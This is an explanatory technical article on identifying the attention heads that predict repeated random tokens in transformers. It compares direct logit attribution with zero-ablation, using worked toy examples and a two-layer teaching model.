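# Logit attribution and zero-ablation as evidence for which attention heads predict repeated tokens

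## What is the repeated-sequence task, and what would it mean for a head to matter in it?

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, it scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. Its attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still study, has 144 heads. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a trained network computes. Researchers often start by picking a narrow behaviour and asking which heads produce it.

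A model that sees a block of random tokens twice in a row can often predict the second copy, and a few attention heads seem to be responsible for most of this ability. Two measurements help to find them. Direct logit attribution measures how much a head's output directly adds to the score of the correct token. Zero-ablation measures how much worse the model does when the head's output is set to zero. Researchers use either number to argue that a head "matters", but the word has several meanings, and a head can matter in one sense and not in another.

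### Building the task

Each input in the repeated-sequence task is a special start token followed by two copies of the same block of N tokens, which are drawn at random from the vocabulary. The start token is at position 0, the first copy fills positions 1 to N, and the second fills positions N + 1 to 2N. The model's scores at each position are its prediction for the token at the next position.

Nothing in the first copy helps a model predict the next token. The small teaching model described below has a vocabulary of 50,278 tokens. If all of them are equally likely, the lowest average loss any predictor can achieve is about 10.8, where the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The predictor's top guess would be right about once in 50,000 tries. A trained model typically does worse than 10.8 here, because it gives higher probability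 to sequences that look like language. The first copy therefore serves as the baseline, since it has the same tokens in the same order but no earlier copy to predict them from.

A model that can look up what followed the current token in the first copy can predict nearly every token in the second copy correctly. The exception is the second copy's first token, which the model has to predict from position N, before anything has repeated. That leaves N − 1 predictable tokens.

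The task uses random tokens because a model might predict repeated ordinary text without tracking the repetition. If it reads the opening of a famous speech twice, it might complete the second copy from what it memorised in training. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, also found that models with a single attention layer use much of their capacity to copy earlier tokens to places where those tokens would plausibly fit. On ordinary text, a head that does this could be mistaken for one that tracks the repetition. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, give this as their reason for studying heads on random sequences, where no token fits any place better than another.

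Even with random tokens, a model can lower its loss on the second copy without following the sequence, by favouring tokens that have already appeared, regardless of order. With a block of 50, it could give each of them a probability of 1/50, and its loss would fall from 10.8 to about 3.9, but its top guess would be right only one time in 50. Accuracy (the share of second-copy tokens that the model ranks first) is therefore much better evidence of sequence-following than a fall in loss. Chance duplicates are a smaller problem. A block of 50 random tokens has about a 2.4% chance of containing the same token twice, in which case "what followed this token before" has two answers.

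### What a head reads and writes

At every position, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream. It starts as a vector representing the token at that position, and every part of the model then adds its output to it. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the residual stream into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. A final step converts the logits into probabilities.

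An attention head computes its output at position i in the following way:

$$h_i = W_O W_V \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position j as the head receives it, and $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight from position i to position j. For each i, the weights are positive and add up to one. Each position produces a query vector and a key vector, and $A_{ij}$ is large when the query at i lines up with the key at j. This query-key side of the head determines where it attends. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ form the output-value side, which determines what the head writes once it has attended somewhere. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two sides are separable, and much of the trouble in interpreting these heads comes from treating evidence about one side as evidence about the other.

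Their paper also points out that the heads in a layer work in parallel and add their outputs to the residual stream. Direct logit attribution relies on this to measure what a single head's output contributes to a single logit.

### Two heads in sequence

The standard account of how a transformer solves the task has two steps. At each position, a previous-token head in an early layer attends to the position before it and writes the identity of the token there into the residual stream. An induction head in a later layer then attends to a position where this written identity matches the current token. The token at that position is the one that followed the current token last time, and the induction head raises its logit.

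With the block A B C the sequence is a start token followed by A B C A B C, and the two steps give this:

| Position | Token | Previous-token record | Induction head attends to | Logit that rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | start | start token | none |
| 2 | B | A | start token | none |
| 3 | C | B | start token | none |
| 4 | A | C | position 2 | B |
| 5 | B | A | position 3 | C |
| 6 | C | B | position 4 | A |

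At position 4 the current token is A. Position 2 stores the information that the token before it was A, so the induction head attends there, finds B, and raises the logit of B, the correct next token. The last row follows the same rule, but the sequence ends at position 6, so there is no next token to score. In the first copy, the head finds no match. Elhage and colleagues observed that induction heads then attend to the start token and do nothing, which is one practical reason to include a start token.

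An ideal induction head attends the same distance back from every position in the second copy. The token at position i also appears at position i − N, and the head attends to the token after that earlier appearance, at i − N + 1, which is N − 1 positions back. For a block of three tokens, this distance is two positions, as in the table. In a grid with attending positions as rows and attended positions as columns, the head's attention forms a stripe N − 1 cells to the left of the diagonal.

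This mechanism needs two layers. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the first B and the second A initially share no information, so a query from the second A has nothing to match at B's position. A head in an earlier layer has to copy the identity of the first A into B's position. Heads in the same layer cannot do this for each other because they all read the residual stream before any of them writes to it. In a two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found a single first-layer head that attended mostly to the previous token and whose output fed the keys of several second-layer heads. Those second-layer heads were the induction heads, and they worked on random repeated tokens as well as on prose.

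This is the minimal version. Some induction heads match on two or more preceding tokens, which would help with the duplicates mentioned above. Models whose residual stream carries position information could also use a different mechanism based on arithmetic with positions.

### The induction score, and its limits

The stripe suggests a simple number. For each position in the second copy, take the attention that a head pays to the position N − 1 places back, and average:

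$$\text{induction score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=N+1}^{2N} A_{i,\;i-(N-1)}$$

A score of 1 means all of the head's attention goes to the token after the earlier occurrence. With a block of 50, a head that spread its attention evenly over everything before it would score about 0.014, so a score of 0.3 is far above chance. Some versions leave out the final position because it has no next token to predict, which changes the values slightly. The score takes little enough compute to calculate for every head in a model, and Nanda did this for about 40 open models in *Induction Mosaic*.

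Olsson and colleagues use a closely related score as one half of their definition of an induction head. They require a head to show both prefix matching and copying on a repeated random sequence. Prefix matching means that the head attends to the token that would come next if the sequence repeated. (Part of their wording, taken literally, describes the token before the earlier match, but their gloss makes clear that they mean the token after it.) Copying means that the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. To measure prefix matching, they take 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, repeat them four times after a start token, and average the relevant attention weights. To measure copying, they pass the head's output through the unembedding and calculate the attended token's share of the total rise in logits. Both scores are continuous, so the definition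 sets no sharp cutoff, though they report that a clear subset of heads scores far above chance.

The definition needs its second half because the induction score uses only $A$, not $W_V$ or $W_O$. Of two heads with identical attention, both scoring 0.9, one could raise the logit of B and the other lower it. A head could also attend to B but write only a tiny vector from that position. In practice the two properties tend to go together. Olsson and colleagues found that heads with high prefix-matching scores were more likely to have positive copying scores. But that is a correlation across heads, so a claim about one head still requires measuring what that head writes.

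The score can miss heads as well. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) also starts from random tokens, but it looks for heads that copy whole words of several tokens, by intervening on the model and measuring the effect. These heads attend to the ends of those words instead of to the next token, so a search for the usual stripe would probably rank many of them low.

### A small model to practise on

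Many students first try these measurements on a small transformer from the exercises of ARENA, a training course in AI safety engineering. The configuration code in arena-in-12-weeks' *Introduction to mechanistic interpretability*, a companion to those exercises, gives the model two layers of 12 heads each. The model has no MLPs, the blocks of neurons that alternate with attention in full-sized transformers, and no LayerNorm, a step that rescales the residual stream before each part of the model uses it. Position information enters the queries and keys but never the residual stream, which makes the position-arithmetic mechanism much harder to build. The trained weights are public as callummcdougall's *attn_only_2L_half*, a 184 MB file. This roughly matches the configuration, which implies about 83.5 million weights, or 167 MB at two bytes each. The file size can't confirm the number of heads,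 because 12 heads of 64 dimensions take up as much space as eight heads of 96.

Researchers name heads by layer and index, counting from zero, so 1.4 is the fifth head in the second layer. According to arena-in-12-weeks, heads 1.4 and 1.10 in this model usually have strong induction scores, and 0.7 is a prominent previous-token head. These labels apply only within one model. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) studies a similar two-layer attention-only model, but with eight heads per layer and LayerNorm. In that model, the previous-token head is 0.0 and the induction heads are 1.5 and 1.6.

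The teaching model is an easy test case, perhaps too easy, because it has two simplifying properties that larger models lack. It has no LayerNorm, so the logits are an exact sum of separate contributions. It also has only two layers, so nothing comes after a second-layer head except the unembedding, and any effect the head has on the prediction at its own position is direct.

### Five things "this head matters" can mean

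If someone runs both measurements on this model and reports that head 1.4 matters for the task, the weakest reading is that 1.4 *writes the answer directly*. This means that its output, sent straight through the unembedding, raises the logit of the correct token, which is what direct logit attribution measures. In the two-step account, the induction head (1.4) should do this, but the previous-token head (0.7) need not. At the position of B, 0.7 writes the information that A came before, which helps 1.4 find a match but need not raise B's logit.

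A head could also matter in the sense that removing its output makes the model get fewer second-copy tokens right. In this sense, head 0.7 could matter as much as 1.4 or more, since without its records the later heads have nothing to match against. Zero-ablation tests this kind of claim, which is about how much one trained model relies on one head and depends on what the experimenter puts in the head's place.

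The claim that *the task cannot be done without the head* is much stronger than the claim that removing the head hurts performance, though the two are easily confused. If removing head 1.4 lowered accuracy from 95% to 80%, the removal would hurt, but the model would still be doing the task. The head would be necessary only if removing it lowered accuracy to near the first-copy baseline. If 1.4 and 1.10 both copy the right token, the model may still do the task if either one is removed but fail if both are, in which case the pair is necessary but neither head is necessary on its own.

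Another possible claim is that the head *suffices together with a few others*. Testing this means keeping heads 0.7, 1.4 and perhaps 1.10, removing the other 21 or 22, and checking whether the model can still predict the second copy. Removing heads one at a time can't test this claim, because each run leaves 23 heads in place, any of which might be helping with the prediction.

The most ambitious reading is that the head *carries out a stated algorithm*, for instance "find the earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next". One way to test this is to replace the head's attention with an idealised pattern and compare the increase in loss with that from ablating the head. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did this for two-layer attention-only models in a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. Exact previous-token attention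 recovered 99% of the loss difference for the previous-token head, so that description is close to complete. For the induction head, attending only to the start token and to exact one-token matches recovered about 65%, and allowing two-token matches added another 10 points, which leaves about a quarter of the difference unexplained.

*causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies a stricter test to a hypothesis about a small model, scrambling everything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. The simple account of induction explained only 35% of the loss, and a somewhat more general one explained 89%. The induction heads used information from a variety of paths beyond previous-token heads and the tokens themselves. *some common confusion about induction heads* points out that "induction head" can mean either a behaviour on repeated random tokens or a specific two-head mechanism, and that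 finding the behaviour in a large model does not establish the mechanism there. Attribution and ablation have the same limitation, because each gives one number per head, and many different algorithms could produce that number.

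## How does direct logit attribution score a head?

Direct logit attribution needs only one ordinary run of the model. A transformer computes its logits by adding up the outputs of its components and applying a linear map to the total. Because the map is linear, applying it to each output separately and then adding the results gives the same logits. The result for each head's output is that head's contribution to each logit.

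### One sum, split by head

The unembedding contains one vector for each token in the vocabulary. If $w_t$ is the vector for token t, the logit of t at position i is the dot product of $w_t$ and the final residual stream there (multiply matching entries, then add the products). The small teaching model has no MLPs and no LayerNorm, so its final residual stream is just the current token's embedding $e_i$ plus the outputs of its 24 heads. The logit is then

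$$z_i(t) = w_t\cdot x_i^{\text{final}} = w_t\cdot e_i + \sum_{k} w_t\cdot h_i^{(k)}$$

where $h_i^{(k)}$ is the output of head k at position i. The term $w_t\cdot h_i^{(k)}$ is that head's direct logit attribution for t. It is positive if the head's output points along $w_t$, negative if it points the other way, and zero if the two are at right angles. A model with MLPs has extra terms of the same kind, since an MLP's output is one more item in the sum, however complicated the MLP is inside.

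The formula is an identity, so its terms must add up to the logit the model produced. Anyone implementing it should check that they do. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for a library used for this kind of research, runs a similar check on GPT-2 small. It recomputes an average logit difference from the final residual stream and gets 3.552, the same as the model's output. But checking the total will not catch an off-by-one error in the choice of t. The logits at position i predict the token at position i + 1, so t must be the token at i + 1.

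An older technique, the logit lens, applies the unembedding to the residual stream after each layer to show how the prediction develops with depth. Elhage and colleagues argue for splitting the residual stream into the outputs of individual components instead, because the stream is only the sum of those outputs.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a toy model with four heads reads the start token and then A B C A B C. At position 4, the second A, the correct next token is B. The rival is C, the remaining token in the block.

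| Item in the sum | Logit of B | Logit of C | Margin, B minus C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of A | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Previous-token head | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Head X | 6.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Head Y | 4.5 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| Head Z | −2.0 | −0.1 | −1.9 |
| Total | 9.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

A margin of 4.0 means that the model gives B about 55 times the probability of C, since $e^4 \approx 55$. Head X contributes most of the margin and looks like an induction head. Head Y raises B and C by nearly the same amount, as a head would if it favoured every token that had already appeared, regardless of order. Head Z reduces the correct answer's margin.

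The previous-token head scores close to zero because the formula attributes its contribution to X, so the score understates how much the model relies on it. Early heads can also get a large score for an output that later heads erase before it reaches the unembedding. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Dao, Lau and colleagues, 2023) reports this in a four-layer model. Direct scores are easiest to interpret for heads near the end of the network.

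### Splitting a head's score by source position

A head's output is itself a sum over the positions it attends to, so its score splits again:

$$w_t\cdot h_i = \sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\,\bigl(w_t\cdot W_O W_V\, x_j\bigr)$$

Each term is an attention weight multiplied by the amount that one unit of attention to position j would add to the logit of t. In the example, suppose X puts 0.9 of its attention on position 2, where B is, and 0.1 on the start token. If the bracket is 6.6 at position 2 and 0.6 at the start token, the score is 0.9 × 6.6 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 6.0, and nearly all of it comes from the position that the induction account predicts. Head Z might put 0.8 of its attention on the same position with a bracket of −2.5, which contributes −2.0. Both heads would have high induction scores, but the split shows that attention to position 2 raises the logit of t in X and lowers it in Z.

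Code can compute these scores without building the full output vector for every pair of positions. The pseudocode in *Who is In Charge?* (2025), which studies prompts with conflicting instructions, projects $w_t$ back through the head's output matrix once. It then takes the dot product of the result with each position's value vector and multiplies by the attention weight. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses the same split and sums the terms over stretches of the prompt to compare how much two sources of text contribute to the next token. For the repeated-sequence task, the natural groups are the position N − 1 places back, the start token, and all other positions.

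The source split is better evidence about a head than its attention pattern alone. An induction head's attention to the start token looks strong in a plot of attention weights, but Elhage and colleagues point out that the value vectors at such resting positions are small, so the head moves little from them. They therefore plot attention weights multiplied by the length of the value vector. The source split also accounts for direction, which matters because a long vector at right angles to $w_t$ adds nothing to the logit.

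According to TransformerLens, a head moves whatever the residual stream contains at a position, which may have little to do with the token there. A term for position j therefore isn't the same as a contribution from the *token* at j. In the two-step account, position 2 contains both B's embedding and the previous-token head's record of A, and X could in principle copy either.

There is evidence that this complication is minor in small models. Elhage and colleagues recorded a two-layer model's attention patterns, then reran the model with those patterns fixed, controlling what each head could read from earlier heads. In the first rerun, no head's output reached the residual stream, so only the embedding affected the logits. In the second, the heads added the outputs they had computed from embeddings alone. A further rerun let heads pass on what earlier heads had written. The improvement in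 loss at each stage measures how much paths of that length contribute. Paths through two heads in a row added little, and among single heads the second layer mattered more than the first. This suggests that what second-layer heads copy comes mostly from the embeddings. It doesn't suggest that previous-token heads are unimportant, because fixing the attention patterns leaves the matching step intact.

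### LayerNorm and biases

Full-sized models usually put a normalisation step between the final residual stream and the unembedding. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies each entry by a learned gain γ, and adds a learned bias β. Subtracting a mean and multiplying by γ both split cleanly across a sum. Dividing by σ does not, because σ depends on all the items together. The usual solution is to measure σ in the ordinary run and treat it as a constant:

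$$z_i(t) = \sum_{c}\frac{w_t\cdot\bigl(\gamma\odot(c_i-\bar c_i)\bigr)}{\sigma_i} + w_t\cdot\beta + b_t$$

Here c runs over everything that wrote to the residual stream (the embedding, heads, MLPs and any layer biases), $\bar c_i$ is the mean of that item's entries, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and $b_t$ is the unembedding's bias for token t, if it has one. With $\sigma_i$ fixed at its measured value, the terms again add up exactly to the model's logit. Some newer designs also normalise a layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026), a study of which components carry individual predictions in 18 transformers, also fixes those extra scale factors at their measured values.

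The fixed scale is therefore harmless as long as the scores only describe how this run produced this logit. It becomes an assumption when a score is read as what the head *does*, because the head's own output helped to set σ. A head that writes a long vector at right angles to every $w_t$ would score zero on every token, yet it would increase σ, which would shrink all the logits and make the model less confident. TransformerLens uses this approximation because σ is a global property of the residual stream, while only a few directions matter to any one component. That seems reasonable for one head among 144, but less so for a head that writes an unusually large vector or for a group of heads removed together, since the normalisation then shifts.

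All the items at one position share the same σ, so it can't change the ranking of heads there. But σ varies between positions, so averaging a head's score over the second copy gives more weight to positions where σ is small.

Some biases belong to no head. The terms $w_t\cdot\beta$ and $b_t$ depend only on the candidate token, so the model adds them whatever the input is. TransformerLens folds them into a single bias per token, described there as roughly reflecting how common each token is. In GPT-2 small, this bias raises the logit of " John" by about 1 relative to " Mary". Each attention layer may also have an output bias that its heads share, which should get its own row in the table. A head's value vectors may have a bias too. Because attention weights add up to one, this bias contributes the same vector at every position wherever the head attends, so a researcher can count it with the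 head or with the layer. Counting it with the layer avoids mistaking a constant for information the head retrieved from the input.

### Why a margin is safer than a raw logit

The model turns logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p(t)=\frac{e^{z(t)}}{\sum_v e^{z(v)}}$$

Adding the same constant to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, so no probability changes. A head that raised every logit by 3 would have an attribution of +3 for the correct token at every position but no effect on any prediction.

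Real models have large constants of this sort. Oskin measured a typical logit of about −78 for the token that GPT-2 ranks first. In the TransformerLens demonstration, which uses the same 124-million-parameter model, the top-ranked token, " Mary", has a logit of +18. The prompts differ, but most of the gap is probably because TransformerLens subtracts the average unembedding vector from every $w_t$ when it loads the model. This changes every raw logit without changing the model's predictions.

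Subtracting the average vector amounts to using a margin against the vocabulary average:

$$(w_t-\bar w)\cdot h_i = w_t\cdot h_i-\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v} w_v\cdot h_i$$

where V is the vocabulary size. A margin against one rival token r uses $w_t - w_r$ instead. Both remain linear, so they split by head and source position just as a raw logit does. The log probability of the correct token is also immune to constants, and it is closer to what the model was trained on, but it contains the logarithm of a sum of exponentials and so has no such split.

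The score's meaning depends on the choice of rival. Suppose that head Y in the example adds nothing on average to tokens outside the block. Y then scores 4.5 against the vocabulary average (ignoring the block's tiny share of it), almost as much as X, but only 0.8 against C. The score against the average measures whether Y favours B over an arbitrary token, which any head that boosts recently seen tokens will do. Comparing B with C instead tests whether Y favours the token that comes *next* over one that merely appeared. To support a claim that a head follows the sequence, the rival (or an average of several) must therefore come from the same block. Fixed per-token biases also cancel on average here, because the correct token and the rival come from the same random pool. TransformerLens gets the same cancellation in its own task, where the model has to pick one of two names, by using every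 pair of names in both roles.

The choice of competing token depends on the task. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) studies prompts containing a statement that contradicts a fact the model has learned, and scores heads by the logit of the token copied from the prompt minus that of the factually correct token. Oskin uses the strongest competing token, which is useful because the margin reaches zero exactly when the model's top choice changes. But the strongest competitor can differ between positions, so an average over positions can mix comparisons against different tokens.

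A margin can also pick up heads that help by lowering the logits of wrong answers. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) examined a model that places digits in a grid and found heads that each cover one region, such as a group of columns. When a digit is already in a column, the head lowers that digit's logit for the column's other cells. Replacing the outputs of two such heads with their averages moved the target logits by about 1.4 and 1.7, compared with about −0.2 in the control comparison. Such a head might add nothing to the correct digit's raw logit, so looking only at that logit would miss it.

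Oskin's data suggest how often the choice between a raw logit and a margin matters. He removed sets of components of various sizes and recorded the drop in the predicted token's raw logit and the drop in its margin over the strongest competitor. On GPT-2, the two measures disagreed about the direction of the effect in 39% of cases at the median set size and 45% at the worst. The median figures were 30% for OLMo-2 1B, 5% for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 3% for a model that Oskin trained on GPT-2's architecture. These percentages don't carry over directly to attribution scores from an untouched run, because in removal experiments rescaling by the final normalisation moves all the logits together. They are still a strong reason to distrust raw logits, and a low figure for one model doesn't mean the figure will be low for another.

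### How much of the sum cancels

In the toy example, only head Z lowers the logit of B, at −2.0 against a total of 9.0. Real predictions involve far more cancellation. Oskin scored every MLP neuron and every attention channel (one dimension of a head's internal output, 64 per head in GPT-2 small) with a formula that combines the centred unembedding and the fixed normalisation. Across the 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token totalled a median of seven times the net contribution. The ratio was 20 for Oskin's own baseline model.

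This makes any statement of the form "these components carry 90% of the prediction" depend heavily on which total the 90% refers to. The baseline model has 46,080 such components. For the same predictions and scores, it takes a median of 53 components to reach 90% of the net total. It takes 11,974 to reach 90% of the positive contributions, and 23,971 to reach 90% of the total when every contribution counts as positive.

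The same ambiguity affects statements about heads. Head X contributes 6.0 to the logit of B, which is 67% of the net total, 55% of the positive contributions, or 46% of the absolute total. It also contributes 5.5 to the margin of 4.0, or 138%. All of these percentages are correct, but a percentage means little without its denominator. Reporting signed scores in logits alongside their total avoids the problem.

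The factor of seven probably overstates the cancellation between whole heads. A head's score is the sum of its channels' contributions, so opposing contributions inside one head cancel within that score. Merging components this way can reduce the total of opposing contributions but never increase it. The teaching model also has no MLP neurons, which make up four fifths of the components in the baseline.

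The purpose of the negative contributions is less clear. Oskin thinks they are mostly a side effect of the model keeping its residual stream organised. He looked for components that specifically suppress a competing token, using pairs of contexts that end in the same four tokens but lead to different predictions. Removing eight of the losing token's suppressors made the model predict that token in 8% to 26% of pairs, and the contributions against it looked no different from those against any other token. At the level of whole heads, however, some negative scores are large and concentrated. TransformerLens reports that when GPT-2 small has to choose between two names, heads 9.6 and 9.9 contribute strongly to the correct answer, while 10.7 and 11.10 contribute strongly against it. Both results could be right, since Oskin averaged over ordinary text and the naming task is narrow. A head with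 a strongly negative score on repeated tokens should therefore have its own row in the results, but the score alone doesn't show whether the head is specifically suppressing a token or lowering its score as a side effect.

### What the scores look like on repeated sequences

To score a head on the whole task, a researcher averages its margin over the positions whose next token is predictable:

$$S_k=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=N+1}^{2N-1}\bigl(w_{t_{i+1}}-w_{r_i}\bigr)\cdot h_i^{(k)}$$

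where $t_{i+1}$ is the correct next token and $r_i$ is the rival. The same average over positions 1 to N − 1 gives the first-copy baseline. A head that scores 3 in both copies is not using the repetition. It is also worth looking at the unaveraged scores, as a grid with heads as rows and positions as columns, because a head that scores 5 at every position and one that scores 50 at a tenth of them have the same average.

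For the two-layer teaching model, the two-step account predicts that the embedding row of the grid will be weak throughout, because a direct path from the current token to the next can only reflect which tokens tend to follow which, and random tokens have no such tendencies. The rows for the induction heads, 1.4 and 1.10, should be close to zero in the first copy and positive at every position in the second, with the source split pointing N − 1 places back each time. The row for 0.7, the previous-token head, should be near zero in both copies. Other first-layer heads could have positive raw scores in both copies if they boost tokens that have already appeared, but these scores should mostly vanish when the correct token is compared with a rival from the same block.

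Elhage and colleagues made this kind of measurement for head 1.8, an induction head in their two-layer model. They computed its contribution to the logit of the actual next token in the opening of a Harry Potter book, where names such as "Dursley" are split into several tokens and recur, and displayed it beside the head's attention. For random tokens repeated three times, they showed the length-weighted attention instead. That attention shows where the heads read from and how much they move, but not which logits they raise. For random repeats, the evidence about logits comes from the copying score of Olsson and colleagues, which also passes a head's output through the unembedding.

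In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to use attribution as a diagnostic tool, with less clear results. They trained models on mostly unique text plus a small portion repeated many times. At the most harmful amount of repetition, the models became much worse at copying. With 3% repeated data, some performed like models a third of their size on a paragraph copied 11 times, while their loss on ordinary text was at worst like that of a model 1.15 times smaller. Induction scores also fell.

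Hernandez and colleagues wanted to know whether training on repeated data had weakened the induction head or caused other heads to interfere with it. They compared two attention-only models with two layers each, one trained normally and one trained with the most harmful amount of repetition. They gave both models a Harry Potter paragraph twice in a row and coloured the text by how much each head contributed directly to the logits. Head 0 appeared to be the induction head in both models. In the damaged model, the other heads looked somewhat more active during the second copy. The researchers concluded that both effects seemed to be present, but only weakly, and that they had no clear evidence for either.

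The loss on each token was easier to interpret. In "unDursleyish", the normal model gave the correct token, "ley", a probability of 68%, while the damaged model gave it 0.4%. At the second appearance of "Dursley", the normal model gave "ley" 92% and the damaged model gave it 10%.

The paper doesn't explain why attribution was less informative, but the method's arithmetic suggests some reasons. Logits add on the log-odds scale, where going from 68% to 0.4% is a change of about 6.3. Several heads could each account for a small part of that, and a colour plot would show only a slight change in each. Some of the change could also be in the logits of competing tokens, which affect the loss but don't appear in a plot of the correct token's logit. The comparison was also between two separately trained models, which need not share a scale or a constant offset, so a score of 4 may not mean the same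 thing in both. Using margins would have removed the offset but not the difference in scale.

In their discussion, Hernandez and colleagues go further and suggest that a skip-trigram head seems to have entirely replaced the induction head in one two-layer model. A skip-trigram head predicts a token from the current token and a single earlier one, without tracking their order. The attribution plots provide little support for a complete replacement, because both effects look weak in them.

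## How does zero-ablation score a head?

According to *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), most interpretability studies measure a component's importance by the gap in performance between the full model and the model without that component. Zero-ablation does this for a single head by setting its output to zero. The score includes the head's effects through later heads that use its output, so a previous-token head can score high even though its direct logit attribution is close to zero.

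### The procedure

1. Draw a batch of random blocks, repeat each one, run the unmodified model on them and record its logits.
2. Choose a head k. Run the model on the same sequences, but replace $h_i^{(k)}$ with a vector of zeros at every position before it reaches the residual stream. All later components compute their outputs from the changed stream.
3. Compare the two runs on the predictable tokens of the second copy.
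4. Restore the head and repeat steps 2 and 3 for the next one.

The two-layer teaching model has 24 heads, so a full sweep takes 25 runs over the batch. GPT-2 small needs 145.

For a single sequence, accuracy, loss and the average logit of the correct token are

$$\text{Acc}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=N+1}^{2N-1}\mathbf{1}\Bigl[\arg\max_t z_i(t)=t_{i+1}\Bigr]$$

$$L=-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=N+1}^{2N-1}\log p_i(t_{i+1}),\qquad \bar z=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=N+1}^{2N-1}z_i(t_{i+1})$$

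where the bracket counts 1 if the model ranks the correct token first and 0 otherwise. Head k then has three scores:

$$\Delta\text{Acc}_k=\text{Acc}-\text{Acc}^{(k\leftarrow 0)},\qquad \Delta L_k=L^{(k\leftarrow 0)}-L,\qquad \Delta \bar z_k=\bar z-\bar z^{(k\leftarrow 0)}$$

The superscript marks the run without the head. A positive accuracy or loss score means that removing the head made predictions worse, and a positive logit score means that removing it lowered the correct token's logit.

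The toy model with four heads shows that the three scores can rank heads differently. At the second A in A B C A B C, the correct next token is B and the rival is C. Suppose the previous-token head is in the first layer, the other three heads (X, Y and Z) are in the second, and there is no LayerNorm. Removing X, Y or Z then just deletes its row from the sum of logits. Removing the previous-token head also changes the outputs of X and Z, because they no longer have a record to match. Suppose both then attend only to the start token, where X adds 0.6 to the logits of both B and C and Z adds nothing, while Y's output stays the same. The loss column is calculated with B and C as the only candidates.

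| Head removed | Logit of B | Logit of C | Margin | Loss | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 0.02 | B |
| Previous-token head | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.3 | 0.55 | B |
| Head X | 3.0 | 4.5 | −1.5 | 1.70 | C |
| Head Y | 4.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 0.04 | B |
| Head Z | 11.0 | 5.1 | 5.9 | 0.003 | B |

The previous-token head contributed only 0.1 to the margin directly, but removing it lowers the margin by 3.7. The odds of B over C fall from 55 to 1 to about 1.35 to 1, though B is still the top guess. Removing Y lowers the correct token's logit by 4.5, compared with 3.5 for the previous-token head, but barely affects the prediction because Y was also raising C's logit. Removing Z improves the prediction. Accuracy at this position changes only when X is removed.

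### What to expect from the two-layer model

In the teaching model, a second-layer head affects the logits only directly, so removing it lowers the correct token's logit by exactly its direct logit attribution. The ablation sweep therefore mostly adds information about the 12 first-layer heads.

If the two-step account is right, removing the previous-token head, 0.7, should hurt performance the most. Accuracy should fall close to the first-copy baseline unless other first-layer heads write similar records. Removing only one of the induction heads, 1.4 or 1.10, should hurt less, and accuracy might barely drop, though the loss would still rise. Most of the other 21 heads should score near zero, and a few might have negative scores if, like Z, they make the correct token less likely.

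The increase in loss from ablation is concentrated in fewer heads when fewer heads perform each function. The two-layer attention-only models that Scherlis examined for his comment on the paper by Olsson and colleagues often had just one previous-token head and one induction head. Removing either head from such a model should raise the loss a lot, because no other head performs the same function. The teaching model appears to have two strong induction heads, so its second-layer scores may be smaller even if the mechanism is the same.

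### Choices that change the score

The effect of zeroing a head can depend on which positions are zeroed. Zeroing the previous-token head at every position deletes the records of preceding tokens that the induction head searches in the first copy. Zeroing it only in the second copy leaves those records in place and, in the simplest version of the account, would not worsen predictions there. For an induction head in the last layer, the choice makes no difference to predictions in the second copy, because the head's output at a position affects only the prediction at that position.

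A researcher who zeroes only the second copy could therefore conclude that the previous-token head is irrelevant. Running the sweep on each copy separately is more informative. If prediction gets much worse when a head is zeroed in the first copy but only slightly worse when it is zeroed in the second, the head is probably preparing information for later lookup. The difference may be less clear in practice. Olsson and colleagues describe more sophisticated induction heads that also use earlier heads to bring information about preceding tokens into the query, and those induction heads would also depend on what earlier heads write in the second copy.

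Ablating heads one at a time measures what each head adds while all the others are still working. *Induction Heads in Gemma 7B* (2024), a tutorial for the Penzai software library, shows how much this can miss. It gives Gemma 7B, an open Google model with 28 layers of 16 heads, a string of 20 random digits repeated once. The model's accuracy settles at about 5–10% in the first copy, roughly what guessing among ten digits would give, and reaches about 80–100% after the first four digits of the second copy.

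The tutorial picks the ten heads with the highest induction scores and disables them together (by redirecting their attention, as described below), which severely damages the model's copying. Disabling just four of them, 20.13, 21.1, 21.2 and 21.5, is enough to cause the failure. If any one of the four is left working, the model can do the task again. A sweep that removed one head at a time would leave at least three of the four in place on every run, so it would probably show only a small accuracy drop for each.

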